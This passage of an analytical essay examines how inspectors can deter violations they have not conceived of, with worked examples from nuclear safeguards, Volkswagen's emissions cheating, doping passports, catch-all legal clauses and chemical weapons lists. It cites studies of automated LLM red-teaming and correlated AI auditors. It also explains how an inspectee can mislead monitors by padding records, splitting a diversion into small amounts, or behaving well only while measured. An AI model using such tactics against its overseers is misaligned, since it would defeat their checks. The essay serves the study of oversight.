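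Suppose a large company commits 1,000 violations a year across its sites. The inspector catches 20% of the violations that its checks can expose and makes a new estimate each year from that year's record. It can't detect U. Over three years, the company moves from its old methods to U, giving up the rarer of these methods fastest. Assume also that the estimate is exactly right for the kinds the inspector can detect, which favors the method of estimation.

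| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of detectable kinds | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Uses of U | 0 | 500 | 900 |
| Recorded breaches | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Kinds recorded exactly once | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Good–Turing estimate | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| True share of violations of unrecorded kinds | 6% | 52% | 90% |

The estimate falls to zero while the true share rises to 90%. Recorded breaches also fall by 90%, so the inspector has two reasons to believe its work is succeeding.

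The company could also lower the estimate without using U, by deliberately committing petty breaches of familiar kinds. If these added 200 to the first year's record, the estimate would drop from 12/200 to 12/400, or 3%, and the company would pay only some small fines.

With a clean record, the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. An inspector could avoid this by counting visits instead of breaches, but after 60 clean visits the estimated chance of a new kind of result on the next visit would be zero, because one kind had been seen 60 times and no kind exactly once.

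A high estimate is more informative than a low one because an inspectee has little reason to get caught in many new ways. An estimate of 20% is therefore a good argument for more broad search, but an estimate of 0% is not a reason to do less of it.

### Samples that the inspectee can't steer

The inspector can avoid part of the problem by sampling conduct instead of collecting breaches. For example, it could choose 200 transactions at random from a year that has ended and examine each in full. The inspectee can no longer change what it did and can't influence which transactions the inspector picks. The mystery shoppers in Chile had a similar advantage, since vendors couldn't tell them from ordinary customers.

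Random sampling does not help an examiner who sees a violation but fails to recognise it. It also misses anything outside the population sampled. No sample from the declared buildings at Tuwaitha could have included the plant at Tarmiya. The result applies only to the past year, because the inspectee can change its methods as soon as the sampling is over.

The inspector can also hire people, often called a red team, to invent violations. Their ideas don't depend on what the inspectee chooses to do, so the inspector can apply the Good–Turing estimate to their findings. But the estimate then measures how likely the team is to come up with something new, and a team can run out of ideas while many violations remain undiscovered. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an automated red team learned from its successful attacks on a language model. By round 12, its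 attacks succeeded more often than at the start, but those on any given target behaviour had lost 37–39% of their variety by one measure, though part of this loss reflected changes in the attacks' length. An inspector who saw the same few attacks recurring might conclude that few others existed.

More rounds of testing don't necessarily solve this. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates the chance that a weakness survives every round by multiplying its chances of surviving each one. If a team has a 10% chance of finding a violation in each round, the violation has a 35% chance of surviving 10 rounds and almost no chance of surviving 100. If the chance of finding it starts at 10% but halves each round as the team's thinking narrows, the violation has an 81% chance of never being found.

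### Overlap between teams

Another kind of evidence is how often two teams working separately find the same things. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software, in which a code-review team finds flaws but leaves them in place to see whether the testing team finds them too.

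Suppose team A finds 20 kinds of violation, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of what team A found. If it also found half of everything, its 15 kinds imply a total of 30. In general, the estimate is

N = n_A n_B / m,

where m is the number on both lists. The teams have found 25 kinds between them, so about five remain.

If m is 0, the formula breaks down, and a common correction can be falsely reassuring. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies the correction to a case in which one AI reviewer found no defects and another found 12. The corrected estimate is 12 defects in total, which would mean that none remain unseen, but the only evidence for this is that the first reviewer found nothing.

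The method assumes that team B is no more likely to find a violation that team A has found than any other. In practice, some violations are easier for everyone to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, people independently rediscovered some types of vulnerability much more often than others, and severe vulnerabilities more often than less severe ones. Such differences increase the overlap between the teams' findings, which makes the estimated total too low.

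Shared blind spots are the extreme case. Suppose there are 60 kinds of violation, and both teams can conceive of only the same 30. Team A finds 20 of those and team B finds 15, with 10 in common, as before. The estimate is still 30 kinds, which leaves five to find, but 35 actually remain. Planting known flaws to see how many a team catches doesn't reveal the gap either, because whoever plants them must be able to think of them.

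The same bias affects AI reviewers. Two tools that each catch 55% of defects together catch about 80% if their misses are independent, but only 55% if they miss the same ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that combining several readings by an AI auditor gains nothing if the readings don't differ. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models a second reviewer's value as its chance of catching what the first one missed, but assumes figures for that chance rather than measuring them.

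A third team could correct the estimate if it had some chance of finding each kind. Suppose team C comes from a different field, is equally likely to find any of the 60 kinds, and finds 12. On average, five of these will be among the 25 that teams A and B have already found. Comparing the two lists then gives 25 × 12/5 = 60, the true number. Hiring from other professions or countries may bring an inspector closer to such a team, but it can't help with violations that no available person or tool can conceive of.

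## Checking effects and totals instead of listed violations

An inspector can catch a violation it has never conceived of, as long as the violation changes something the inspector measures. A shopkeeper who compares the bottles on the shelves with deliveries and sales will notice if 12 are missing. The count is the same whether customers hid them under their coats, a driver kept part of a delivery, or somebody used a trick the shopkeeper has never heard of.

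Checks like this make it easier to recognise a violation. When the inspector recognised only one trace of U in three, d was 1/6 and the inspector had to visit in every period to deter U. An inspector that treats every unexplained discrepancy as a problem would recognise every trace, which would raise d to 1/2. Visiting in a third of periods would then be enough to deter U.

### Nuclear material accounting

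The International Atomic Energy Agency uses this method to check that nobody is removing plutonium or uranium from declared plants. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the stock that the books imply and the stock that people find when they measure it:

missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 420 kg and ends with 75 kg is missing 5 kg. If the plutonium is in items that an inspector can count, such as complete fuel assemblies, the missing amount should be exactly zero. It is rarely zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error. The inspector must therefore decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm.

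Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution and the balance has a standard error of 2 kg. To limit false alarms to 5%, the inspector sets the alarm at 1.645 × 2, or about 3.3 kg. If M kg are really missing, the chance of an alarm is

Φ((M − 3.3)/2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Plutonium really missing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 kg | 5% |
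| 1 kg | 13% |
| 2 kg | 26% |
| 4 kg | 64% |
| 8 kg | 99% |

The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The 99% figure applies to any way of removing 8 kg, including ways no inspector has imagined, because plutonium that has left the building is no longer there to measure.

This is a much stronger deterrent than broad search. With a penalty of 40, a 99% chance of detection deters any violation that requires 8 kg, unless the violator would gain more than about 4,000. Broad search in every period, with b = 0.25, could deter only gains up to 13.3.

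False alarms weaken the deterrent somewhat, because an inspectee that complies may also suffer for it. Avenhaus derives the condition for this case. If α is the false-alarm rate and f is what a false alarm costs the inspectee, it complies when

x ≥ (g + fα)/(g + b).

For a violation that gains the inspectee 8, as U does, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the threshold from 16.7% to 17.2% if the inspectee loses 5 per false alarm. If nobody can tell false alarms from real ones and the inspectee loses the full 40 each time, the threshold is 20.8%. An honest inspectee would then lose an average of 2 per period and might refuse to sign the agreement.

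A lower alarm level catches more violations but produces more false alarms. Avenhaus shows that an inspector that can credibly announce its false-alarm rate should choose the lowest rate that still makes compliance worthwhile. If U required removing 2 kg and a false alarm reduced the inspectee's payoff by 5, that rate would be about 2.5%.

### How a loss can stay hidden

A standard error of 2 kg is realistic only for a small plant. At plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects an error of about 1% of the material in the balance. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Lyman 2005) cites the physicist Marvin Miller's 1990 calculation of what this means for the large Rokkasho plant in Japan. With one stocktaking a year, the inspector has a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it reaches 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.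 The implied standard error is about 75 kg, so a loss of 8 kg would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were missing.

Closing the accounts more often would help, because less material passes through the plant between stocktakings. Miller found that weekly stocktaking could reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg at a large plant. But a full stocktaking takes about a week, so operators who want more frequent balances have to estimate some of the material while it is still moving through the equipment.

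An inspectee can also spread a loss over several accounting periods. At the small plant, removing 8 kg at once would carry a 99% chance of an alarm. Removing 1 kg in each of eight periods carries a 66% chance of at least one alarm, but an honest plant would have a 34% chance of one too. The inspector can add the eight balances and test the total. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is 2√8, or about 5.7 kg, and the chance of an alarm is 41%. If the whole error comes from a constant bias, such as a badly calibrated scale, the standard error is 16 kg and the chance is only 13%.

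The calculation also assumes that the figures are honest. An operator could remove plutonium and leave the records unchanged, so that the books still balance. To catch this, inspectors must measure some of the containers themselves. The IAEA's formula for the number of containers to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, D is the number that the operator must have emptied to obtain the amount in question, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. Suppose that 100 containers should hold 2 kg each. An operator who wants 8 kg must empty four, and the inspector has to check 44 to have a 90% chance of finding one. But the operator could instead take 80 g from every container. Each would then be only 4% short, which a rough measurement might not reveal.

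The IAEA's glossary lists several other ways to make the accounts balance. An operator might borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or replace fuel assemblies with dummies. It might also exaggerate a legitimate entry, such as the plutonium discarded with waste, until that entry accounts for the loss. Avenhaus and colleagues model material accounting as a game because the inspectee can manipulate the data the statistical test depends on. Lyman points out that at Rokkasho the IAEA has to share its analytical laboratory with the operator, which creates an opportunity for tampering.

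Finally, material that never entered the accounts can't go missing from them. Iraq's undeclared enrichment programme could have continued beside perfectly balanced books.

Inspectors can sometimes detect undeclared material by comparing quantities that have to agree. North Korea gave the IAEA an initial declaration of its nuclear material in May 1992. According to a United Nations account, officials showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said they had separated it in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA found that the plutonium didn't match the waste left over from the process. Its analyses pointed to several operations, so North Korea must have produced more plutonium than it had declared, but the IAEA couldn't tell from them whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

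### After the alarm

In 2005, nuclear material accounts revealed a leak that leak detectors had missed at THORP, a plant that reprocessed used fuel at Sellafield in England. A pipe connection had broken in or before August 2004, and radioactive solution had begun to collect on the floor of a sealed cell. According to Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, nobody noticed because a float had stuck in the gauge that should have measured the liquid, and staff had repeatedly failed to collect samples from the cell. The few samples they did collect contained uranium, but the teams were unsure whose job it was to analyse the results.

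The plant's safety case predicted that staff would find any such leak within days. They took at least eight months to find this one, and they found it through accounts that the company kept to show that it was meeting its non-proliferation commitments. By then, 83,000 litres containing about 160 kg of plutonium had leaked.

The accounts could have helped sooner, because they showed a discrepancy slightly outside the normal tolerance in July and August 2004. The US Department of Energy reports that this did not concern the safeguards staff. They reacted only to a much larger discrepancy in March 2005. An inspector looking for diverted plutonium can't wait that long. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else prepared could turn plutonium oxide into weapon components in one to three weeks.

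Inspectors who find a discrepancy also may not be able to tell what caused it. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Powder sticking to the equipment was a plausible explanation, but the instruments could measure the powder only to within about 15%, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that someone had taken 8 kg. Lyman recounts that the IAEA asked the operator to cut open the equipment and recover the powder, but the operator refused until an advocacy group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg.

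In this case most of the missing plutonium was still in the plant. But an inspector that lacks the concept of a violation will find it hard to dispute an innocent explanation, since it has no other explanation to offer. The check is useful to such an inspector only if it comes with a rule about what the inspectee must do when a discrepancy appears, such as stopping work until it finds the material.

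### Volkswagen's emissions software

Measuring the right quantity doesn't help if the inspectee can tell when it is being measured and behave differently then. American regulators certified new cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected these conditions and reduced emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants. The cars emitted far more of them on the road.

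The people who exposed this were not looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), an engine research centre at West Virginia University. The ICCT hired the centre to test three diesel cars sold in the United States. The centre's researchers drove the cars on five routes in California with portable equipment that measured the exhaust (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). A state laboratory also put two of the cars through the certification test. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

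| Car | Laboratory test | Road tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly route |

The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two cars with these results, A and B, as Volkswagens.

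Thompson and colleagues could rule out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests began with a warm engine, whereas the certification test includes a cold start, which normally increases emissions. While Car A was cleaning its soot filter, its emissions rose by at most about 90%, far too little to explain a factor of 15.

The final report is dated 15 May 2014. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months later, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to California's regulators that they had used a "defeat device". Until then, the regulators had evidence of excess pollution but no confirmed account of how the cars produced it.

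Regulators already had the concept of a defeat device, so Volkswagen's defeat device was not an unconceived violation. But the road tests didn't depend on that concept. They would have produced the same readings if the cars had used a method no engineer outside Volkswagen could have imagined. The tests worked because the software did not recognise them as tests. A car that could detect the portable equipment might have passed on the road as well.

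The ICCT later applied similar reasoning to European diesel cars built before routine road testing began there in 2017. It worked out how much nitrogen oxide a car should emit if its controls were working as expected, and treated much higher levels as a sign of a probable defeat device. Depending on the group, between 77% and 100% of tests and vehicle averages were suspicious by this standard. Investigators can use high readings to choose which cars' software to examine, though the readings can't prove what the software does.

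### The athlete biological passport

Drug tests in sport have mostly looked for particular substances. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* notes that some of these tests require a reference sample of the drug, which laboratories can't always obtain. Laboratories can't have one for a drug they have never heard of.

In 2009 the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced the athlete biological passport, a record of an athlete's blood values over time. Officials look for changes that doping would cause, whichever drug or method the athlete used. For example, athletes can take the hormone erythropoietin (EPO), which makes the body produce more red blood cells, the cells that carry oxygen to the muscles. They can get a similar benefit without a drug by storing some of their own blood and putting it back before a race.

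One of the passport's main markers is the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Another, as *mRNA Biomarkers in Dried Blood Spots May Improve Detection* explains, combines haemoglobin with the percentage of reticulocytes, which are newly made red cells:

OFF-score = haemoglobin − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage),

with haemoglobin in grams per litre. Take an athlete who normally has a haemoglobin level of 150 and 1% reticulocytes, for a score of 90. The athlete reinfuses stored blood, which raises haemoglobin to 160. The body responds by making fewer new cells, and reticulocytes fall to 0.5%. The score is now 160 − 60 × 0.71, or about 118. Each change might look ordinary alone, but the score combines them.

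Healthy athletes differ a great deal in these values, so the passport starts with a range of expected values and uses a Bayesian model to adapt it to the individual as more tests come in. The adapted range can reveal a change that would be unremarkable in the general population.

The passport's sensitivity depends on how the athlete dopes. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* reports a trial in which the passport identified 91.3% of the cyclists who received EPO. The blood values of one cyclist it missed varied about as much as those of a cyclist on placebo. Another study, which began with a high-dose period, found at least one suspicious or abnormal measurement in every participant. In an earlier study, only 63% of people who gave 450 ml of blood, as an athlete would before a later transfusion, were detected.

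Real athletes are probably harder to catch than volunteers. They can take many small doses, and officials can't time blood samples to match because they don't know when the doses are taken. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* also lists poor sensitivity to small doses of EPO among the passport's limitations. Taking small doses is like removing 1 kg of plutonium at a time. However, it limits the athlete's advantage, because doses that leave almost no trace in the blood will usually improve performance less.

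False positives are a serious concern because a doping ban can end a career. The model flags a passport when a main marker falls outside the athlete's own 99% range. According to *Whispers in the Blood*, a panel of experts then reviews the whole record, including secondary markers and any factors that might have affected the blood, such as training at altitude.

A rough calculation shows why the panel is necessary. Suppose that 1,000 athletes each give 20 samples, that 50 of them dope, and that each sample from a clean athlete has an independent 1% chance of being flagged. About 18% of clean athletes, or 173 people, would be flagged at least once. If the passport catches 91.3% of the dopers, it flags 46 of them, so nearly four in five flagged athletes would be clean. The passport can give officials a reason to test an athlete directly. It can also serve as evidence of doping without a positive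 drug test, but only after people have considered the other explanations.

The experts can rule out only the explanations they think of. An unfamiliar illness could make a clean athlete look guilty. The passport would also look normal if an athlete took an unfamiliar drug that improves endurance without affecting these markers. Measuring athletic performance would cover more kinds of doping, and *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* considers a model of how long an athlete can sustain a given power output. But performance also improves with training, equipment and good weather, so this broader measure would pick up more innocent variation.

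### Forbidding everything that is not permitted

An allow-list takes this idea furthest by listing the permitted activities and forbidding everything else. The inspector then only needs to recognise the permitted activities. When the Security Council ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activities except certain uses of isotopes, inspectors could object to any unfamiliar nuclear process without knowing its purpose.

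The main drawback of allow-lists is that they also forbid harmless activities that nobody put on the list. Suppose the inspectee wants to start 40 new activities, each worth 1 to it, and one of them would cause the inspector's side a loss of 20. Forbidding all 40 would sacrifice 40 to avoid a loss of 20, but the ban would be worthwhile if the loss were 200. Allow-lists therefore suit settings where a violation would be very harmful and the inspectee has little need to do anything new.

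The inspector could forbid fewer harmless activities by considering requests to add activities to the list. But it would then have to decide whether each one was safe, and it will approve a request that conceals a harmful use it has never conceived of. As it approves more requests, it comes closer to allowing everything it sees no reason to forbid.

Even a fixed list of permitted activities can include one with a use the inspector has not conceived of. Operators of nuclear plants must be able to discard some plutonium with their waste, for example, but they can also disguise a theft as one of these discards. The danger grows when the inspectee can combine activities. With 20 permitted activities, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five steps. An inspector can examine each of the 20 activities but is unlikely to have examined every sequence.

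An allow-list also doesn't change what the inspector can observe. A hidden production line that isn't on the list automatically breaks the rules, but the inspector must still find some sign of it. In the example with U, an allow-list could help the inspector recognise traces, but d would remain zero if visits never turned any up.

### When checks on effects work

Suppose that every seriously harmful violation changes some measured quantity by at least δ, and that the measurement has a standard error σ that the inspectee can't influence. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of catching any such violation is at least

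Φ(δ/σ − 1.645).

The formula doesn't contain a list of violations, so it holds for the ones the inspector has never conceived of. If this probability exceeds the deterrence threshold for the largest available gain, the inspectee has no reason to commit any of them.

The first assumption is that a harmful violation changes the measured quantity. Plutonium fits this assumption unusually well, because a bomb-maker needs the material itself and can't take it without leaving less behind. But a spy who photographs a weapon design leaves the original in the archive, so even the most careful inventory will find nothing missing. If a violation causes harm without changing the measured quantity, δ is zero and the inspector will catch it only at the false-alarm rate.

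An inspector that is unaware of some violations can't check every violation individually to confirm that it would leave a trace. It needs a general reason why any harmful act must leave one, such as a physical law or an ingredient that nobody can replace. Even a good reason may apply to only one kind of harm. For example, accounts showing that all the plutonium is present provide no evidence about a weapon made from uranium.

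The other assumption is that the inspectee does not control the measurement. An inspectee can gain control by altering the instrument, supplying false data, or behaving well only while the inspector is measuring. The inspector can make this harder by using its own equipment, choosing the time at random, and measuring quantities that must agree with each other. To deceive inspectors, North Korea would have had to make its waste consistent with its plutonium, which is harder than falsifying either one.

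These precautions are themselves responses to tampering that somebody has thought of. An inspector that weighs plutonium doesn't need to imagine every way of carrying it out of the building, but it does need to prevent every way of making the scale read wrong. This is usually a much smaller problem, because the inspector can choose a simple instrument and guard it closely, but can't simplify or guard everything the inspectee does. The inspectee may still know a way to falsify the readings that the inspector has never conceived of, and the readings would then look normal.

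## Terms and payments that cover unlisted actions

An inspector who notices an unfamiliar act still needs grounds to penalise it. Suppose that a visit exposes U, but the agreement mentions only K. The inspectee can reply that it has broken no rule, and a court or treaty body then has to decide. Let x be the probability that the inspector detects U, and r the probability that the court then rules against the inspectee. The inspectee loses 40 if both happen and gains 8 otherwise, so deterrence requires

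xr ≥ 8/48 = 1/6.

If the court rules against U nine times in ten, x must be at least 18.5%, up from the 16.7% needed before. If the court lets every unlisted act pass, even certain detection won't deter them.

The natural remedy is a catch-all clause, which forbids a class of conduct by its purpose or effect instead of by a list. An inspector with no concept of a hidden production line could still write that the inspectee must not conceal any production. Under some conditions, the clause is less effective when drafters also list the violations they know of, as most would.

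### How a list can protect what it leaves out

Economists tell a story about a colleague called Sanford, who wrote a detailed contract for a new house but forgot to mention the roof. The roof leaked, Sanford refused to pay, and the builder won in court. The judge said a leaky roof would normally be unacceptable, but that anyone who wrote such a thorough contract must have considered leaks and decided to accept them.

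Chung and Fortnow (2016) call the story an urban legend in *Loopholes* but take the judge's reasoning seriously. They trace a similar argument to 1788, when James Iredell, later a Supreme Court justice, opposed adding a Bill of Rights to the American constitution. Iredell warned that a list of rights would imply that the government could infringe any right not on it.

Under the legal doctrine *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, mentioning one thing excludes others. For example, if a law bars children under 16 from driving, a 17-year-old may drive. Chung and Fortnow argue that before applying the doctrine, judges consider whether the drafters are likely to have thought of the case at hand.

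Chung and Fortnow's clearest example is an 1892 Supreme Court decision. A federal statute banned bringing foreigners into the United States under a contract to work. It made exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not for pastors. A New York church had hired an English pastor, and the court ruled for the church in an opinion that included seven pages on how religious the country was. They think the justices concluded that the legislators had simply overlooked pastors. Chung and Fortnow admit that the justices may instead have been favouring churches. Their account of how some judges reason is plausible, but they discuss only one other case at similar length, so they give little evidence of how common this reasoning is.

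In the model, a legislator writes a law, and a judge later has to rule on an act that the law may not mention. A great many acts are good, and either one or two are bad, with equal probability. The act that comes to court is equally likely to be good or bad. The legislator has thought of only one or two acts but knows he has missed others. His law always contains a catch-all clause against unfair acts, and he can add a list of particular acts to permit or forbid.

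The judge has to follow the list. If the act is not on it, she can permit or forbid the act at once, or examine it with a "fairness test". The test gives the right answer with probability p and requires effort e from her. A wrong ruling lowers both players' payoffs by 1, but the effort lowers only the judge's.

In this example, p = 0.9, e = 0.1, and the legislator has thought of one bad act and nothing else. A second bad act exists with probability 1/2. If it exists, it will be the act in court with probability 1/4. The table shows how often the judge would rule wrongly.

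| What the legislator writes | What the judge does with unlisted acts | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all clause and the known bad act | Tests them | 6.25% |
| Catch-all clause only | Tests them | 10% |
| Catch-all clause and the known bad act | Permits them at once | 12.5% |

The legislator would like the result in the top row, but the judge has no reason to provide it. Testing costs her 0.2 in total, made up of a 10% chance of error and an effort of 0.1. If she permits an unlisted act at once, she is wrong only if it is bad. The listed act accounts for much of the danger, so that chance is now

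(1/8)/(1/2 + 1/8) = 20%.

It would be about 18% if the legislator had thought of one bad act and one good one, because with two bad acts in existence he would more often have thought of both. The judge can't tell which of these legislators wrote the law, so her estimate is somewhere below 20%, and she permits the act without testing it. (Chung and Fortnow's formulas give 17% and 15%, because they leave out what the judge learns about the number of bad acts when an unlisted one comes to court. The equilibrium is the same with either pair of figures.)

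If the law lists nothing, an act in court has a 50% chance of being bad, so the judge tests it. The legislator therefore prefers to leave the one bad act he knows about off the list, because 10% of rulings are then wrong instead of 12.5%. Chung and Fortnow call this a loophole equilibrium, and for these values it is the only equilibrium in which neither player chooses at random. In it, the legislator lists the bad acts only if he has thought of both.

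The result depends on an accurate test. If the test were right less than 87.5% of the time, this legislator would do better to list the act, even if the judge permitted everything else. The test must also work on acts the legislator never imagined. A judge who could make no sense of such an act would be guessing, and a catch-all clause would then be worth much less than it is in the model.

Even an accurate test penalizes some honest inspectees, because 10% of harmless acts fail it. With a penalty of 40, an inspectee that did something new and harmless would lose 4 on average each time the inspector took it to court.

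### Why a disclaimer may not help

In Chung and Fortnow's model, stating in the law that its list is not exhaustive does not resolve Iredell's worry. They prove that wherever a loophole equilibrium exists without such a statement, one exists with it too. The Bill of Rights includes a provision of this kind, the Ninth Amendment.

With an effort cost of 0.1, the sentence would be useless even if the judge believed it, because testing would leave her no better off. With an effort cost of 0.09, a judge who was sure that the legislator had thought of one bad act and nothing else would test unlisted acts, since a 20% risk of error is worse than a total cost of 0.19. A legislator in that position would like to convince her of it, but one who had also thought of a good act would benefit from the same sentence and could write it just as easily. So the judge learns nothing from the sentence about how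 much the legislator had overlooked.

Leaving out the list is more convincing, because a legislator who had thought of both bad acts would always list them and so avoid every wrong ruling.

The argument weakens if the legislator also counts the judge's effort as his own loss. His loss per case is then 0.2 under a law without a list and 0.125 under a law that lists the known bad act, even if the judge immediately permits everything else, so he lists the act. Chung and Fortnow note that if the two players' aims coincide in this way and writing takes little effort, the legislator always lists every bad act he knows of and trusts the judge with the rest.

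An inspectorate could use this by paying for the court's technical investigations. If that lowered the judge's own effort cost below about 0.08 in the example, she would test unlisted acts whether or not the law had a list. The legislator could then list what he knew and get the best result in the table.

### Chemical weapons on and off the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a catch-all clause for its ban and lists of chemicals for its routine inspections. Under the general-purpose criterion in Article II, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. An annex lists chemicals in three schedules, and Schedule 1 covers the most dangerous ones, which have few or no peaceful uses. Members must declare facilities that work with listed chemicals, and the Organisation for the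 Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, inspects them.

A chemist who develops a new nerve agent as a weapon therefore breaks the ban immediately, but the new agent triggers no routine declaration or inspection. Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, were in this position for more than 20 years. They weren't an unconceived violation, because Western governments knew about them by the 1990s (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020, *Updating the CWC*). These governments kept them out of the treaty negotiations to protect intelligence sources and avoid advertising a new class of weapon.

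In March 2018, somebody used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The same agent later killed a local woman who had sprayed it on her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then began to negotiate the first change to its schedules of listed chemicals.

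*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes two ways of drafting the new entries. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two broad families of molecules, covering at least 300 billion possible structures. Russia proposed a version of the same two families that covered seven structures, and objected that the broad version might include substances with relatively low toxicity. The members adopted the broad families, along with some further chemicals that Russia had proposed. According to the OPCW (2019), the decision was made on 27 November 2019 and took effect on 7 June 2020.

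About ten weeks later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that still wasn't on the list. The agent combined structural features of two of the new entries without belonging to either. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that the amendment left out a family of Novichoks, and their description of that family would fit the OPCW's account of the agent. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long or sophisticated.

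Changing a list also gives an inspectee time to prepare. Members do not have to declare facilities they have already dismantled. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme had begun. If Russia finished the demolition before June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new entries.

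Navalny survived in 2020 but died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) announced that national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his body. This toxin, which is found in South American frogs and can also be synthesised, is not on the schedules. Russia denied the accusation, and its envoy argued that epibatidine was outside the OPCW's mandate, according to Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin?* (2026). Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, replied in the same article that any toxic chemical can fall under the treaty. The treaty's wording supports Blum, since the copy published by the University of Oslo defines toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production".

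The general-purpose criterion, a catch-all clause, let governments call both attacks on Navalny violations without waiting for anyone to amend a list. But investigators looked for the poison only because somebody had collapsed or died. That is a check on effects, and the criterion does little to expose a weapon before its use. The legal scholar Barry de Vries points out in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) that many toxins are not on the schedules and so escape routine declaration and inspection. Members can request a "challenge inspection" when they suspect a violation, but they have been reluctant to do so.

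Listing epibatidine might not have helped much. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine don't have to declare them. Blum suggests that an assassin might need only 10 milligrams, one ten-thousandth of that limit.

A ban based on purpose also requires evidence of purpose. As Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* explains, a violation depends on whether somebody made the chemical in order to kill. Scientists once hoped to turn epibatidine into a painkiller, so a laboratory could have an innocent reason for keeping a small stock, but there is no such explanation for finding it in a prisoner's body.

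After the 2020 poisoning, Britain and 44 other members formally asked Russia to explain what had happened. Kelle reports that Russia sent a long set of documents that did not address their questions. A group of 55 members then repeated the request but did not escalate. In 2026 Blum expected little more than another diplomatic exchange. Some governments have acted on their own. The UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny and Dawn Sturgess* describes sanctions against two research centres and several people for work on toxic chemicals intended for banned purposes, whichever schedule those chemicals might be on. The clause makes an adverse ruling more likely, but deterrence still requires detection and an enforceable penalty.

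Kelle recommends that the members reaffirm the general-purpose criterion. By Chung and Fortnow's logic, a declaration that is easy to make will not persuade anyone to investigate an unlisted chemical if the investigation is burdensome. But the governments that write the schedules also decide how to respond to suspected violations, so they bear the burden of both. The argument for keeping a list short is therefore much weaker here than it was for Iredell.

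### Paying for results instead of listing actions

Every rule so far requires someone to recognise a violation and punish it. A payment scheme can sometimes work without either step by making the other party's unknown options less dangerous.

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a principal who knows only some of the actions available to the agent she hires. Unlike Deng and Li's principal, who never suspects that the agent has hidden options, she allows for any number of them and does not try to assign them probabilities. She can see the agent's output but not its actions. Her payments depend only on output and can never be negative. She judges each contract by the lowest expected profit it could give her, whatever actions the agent turns out to have.

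Suppose she knows that the agent can produce an expected output of 100 at a cost to itself of 25. She offers it half of whatever it produces.

1. With the known method, the agent expects to earn 50 − 25 = 25. It will use a different method only if it expects to earn at least as much.
2. No method has a negative cost, so the agent's expected pay must be at least 25, whichever method it uses.
3. The principal keeps the same amount as she pays the agent, so she also expects at least 25.

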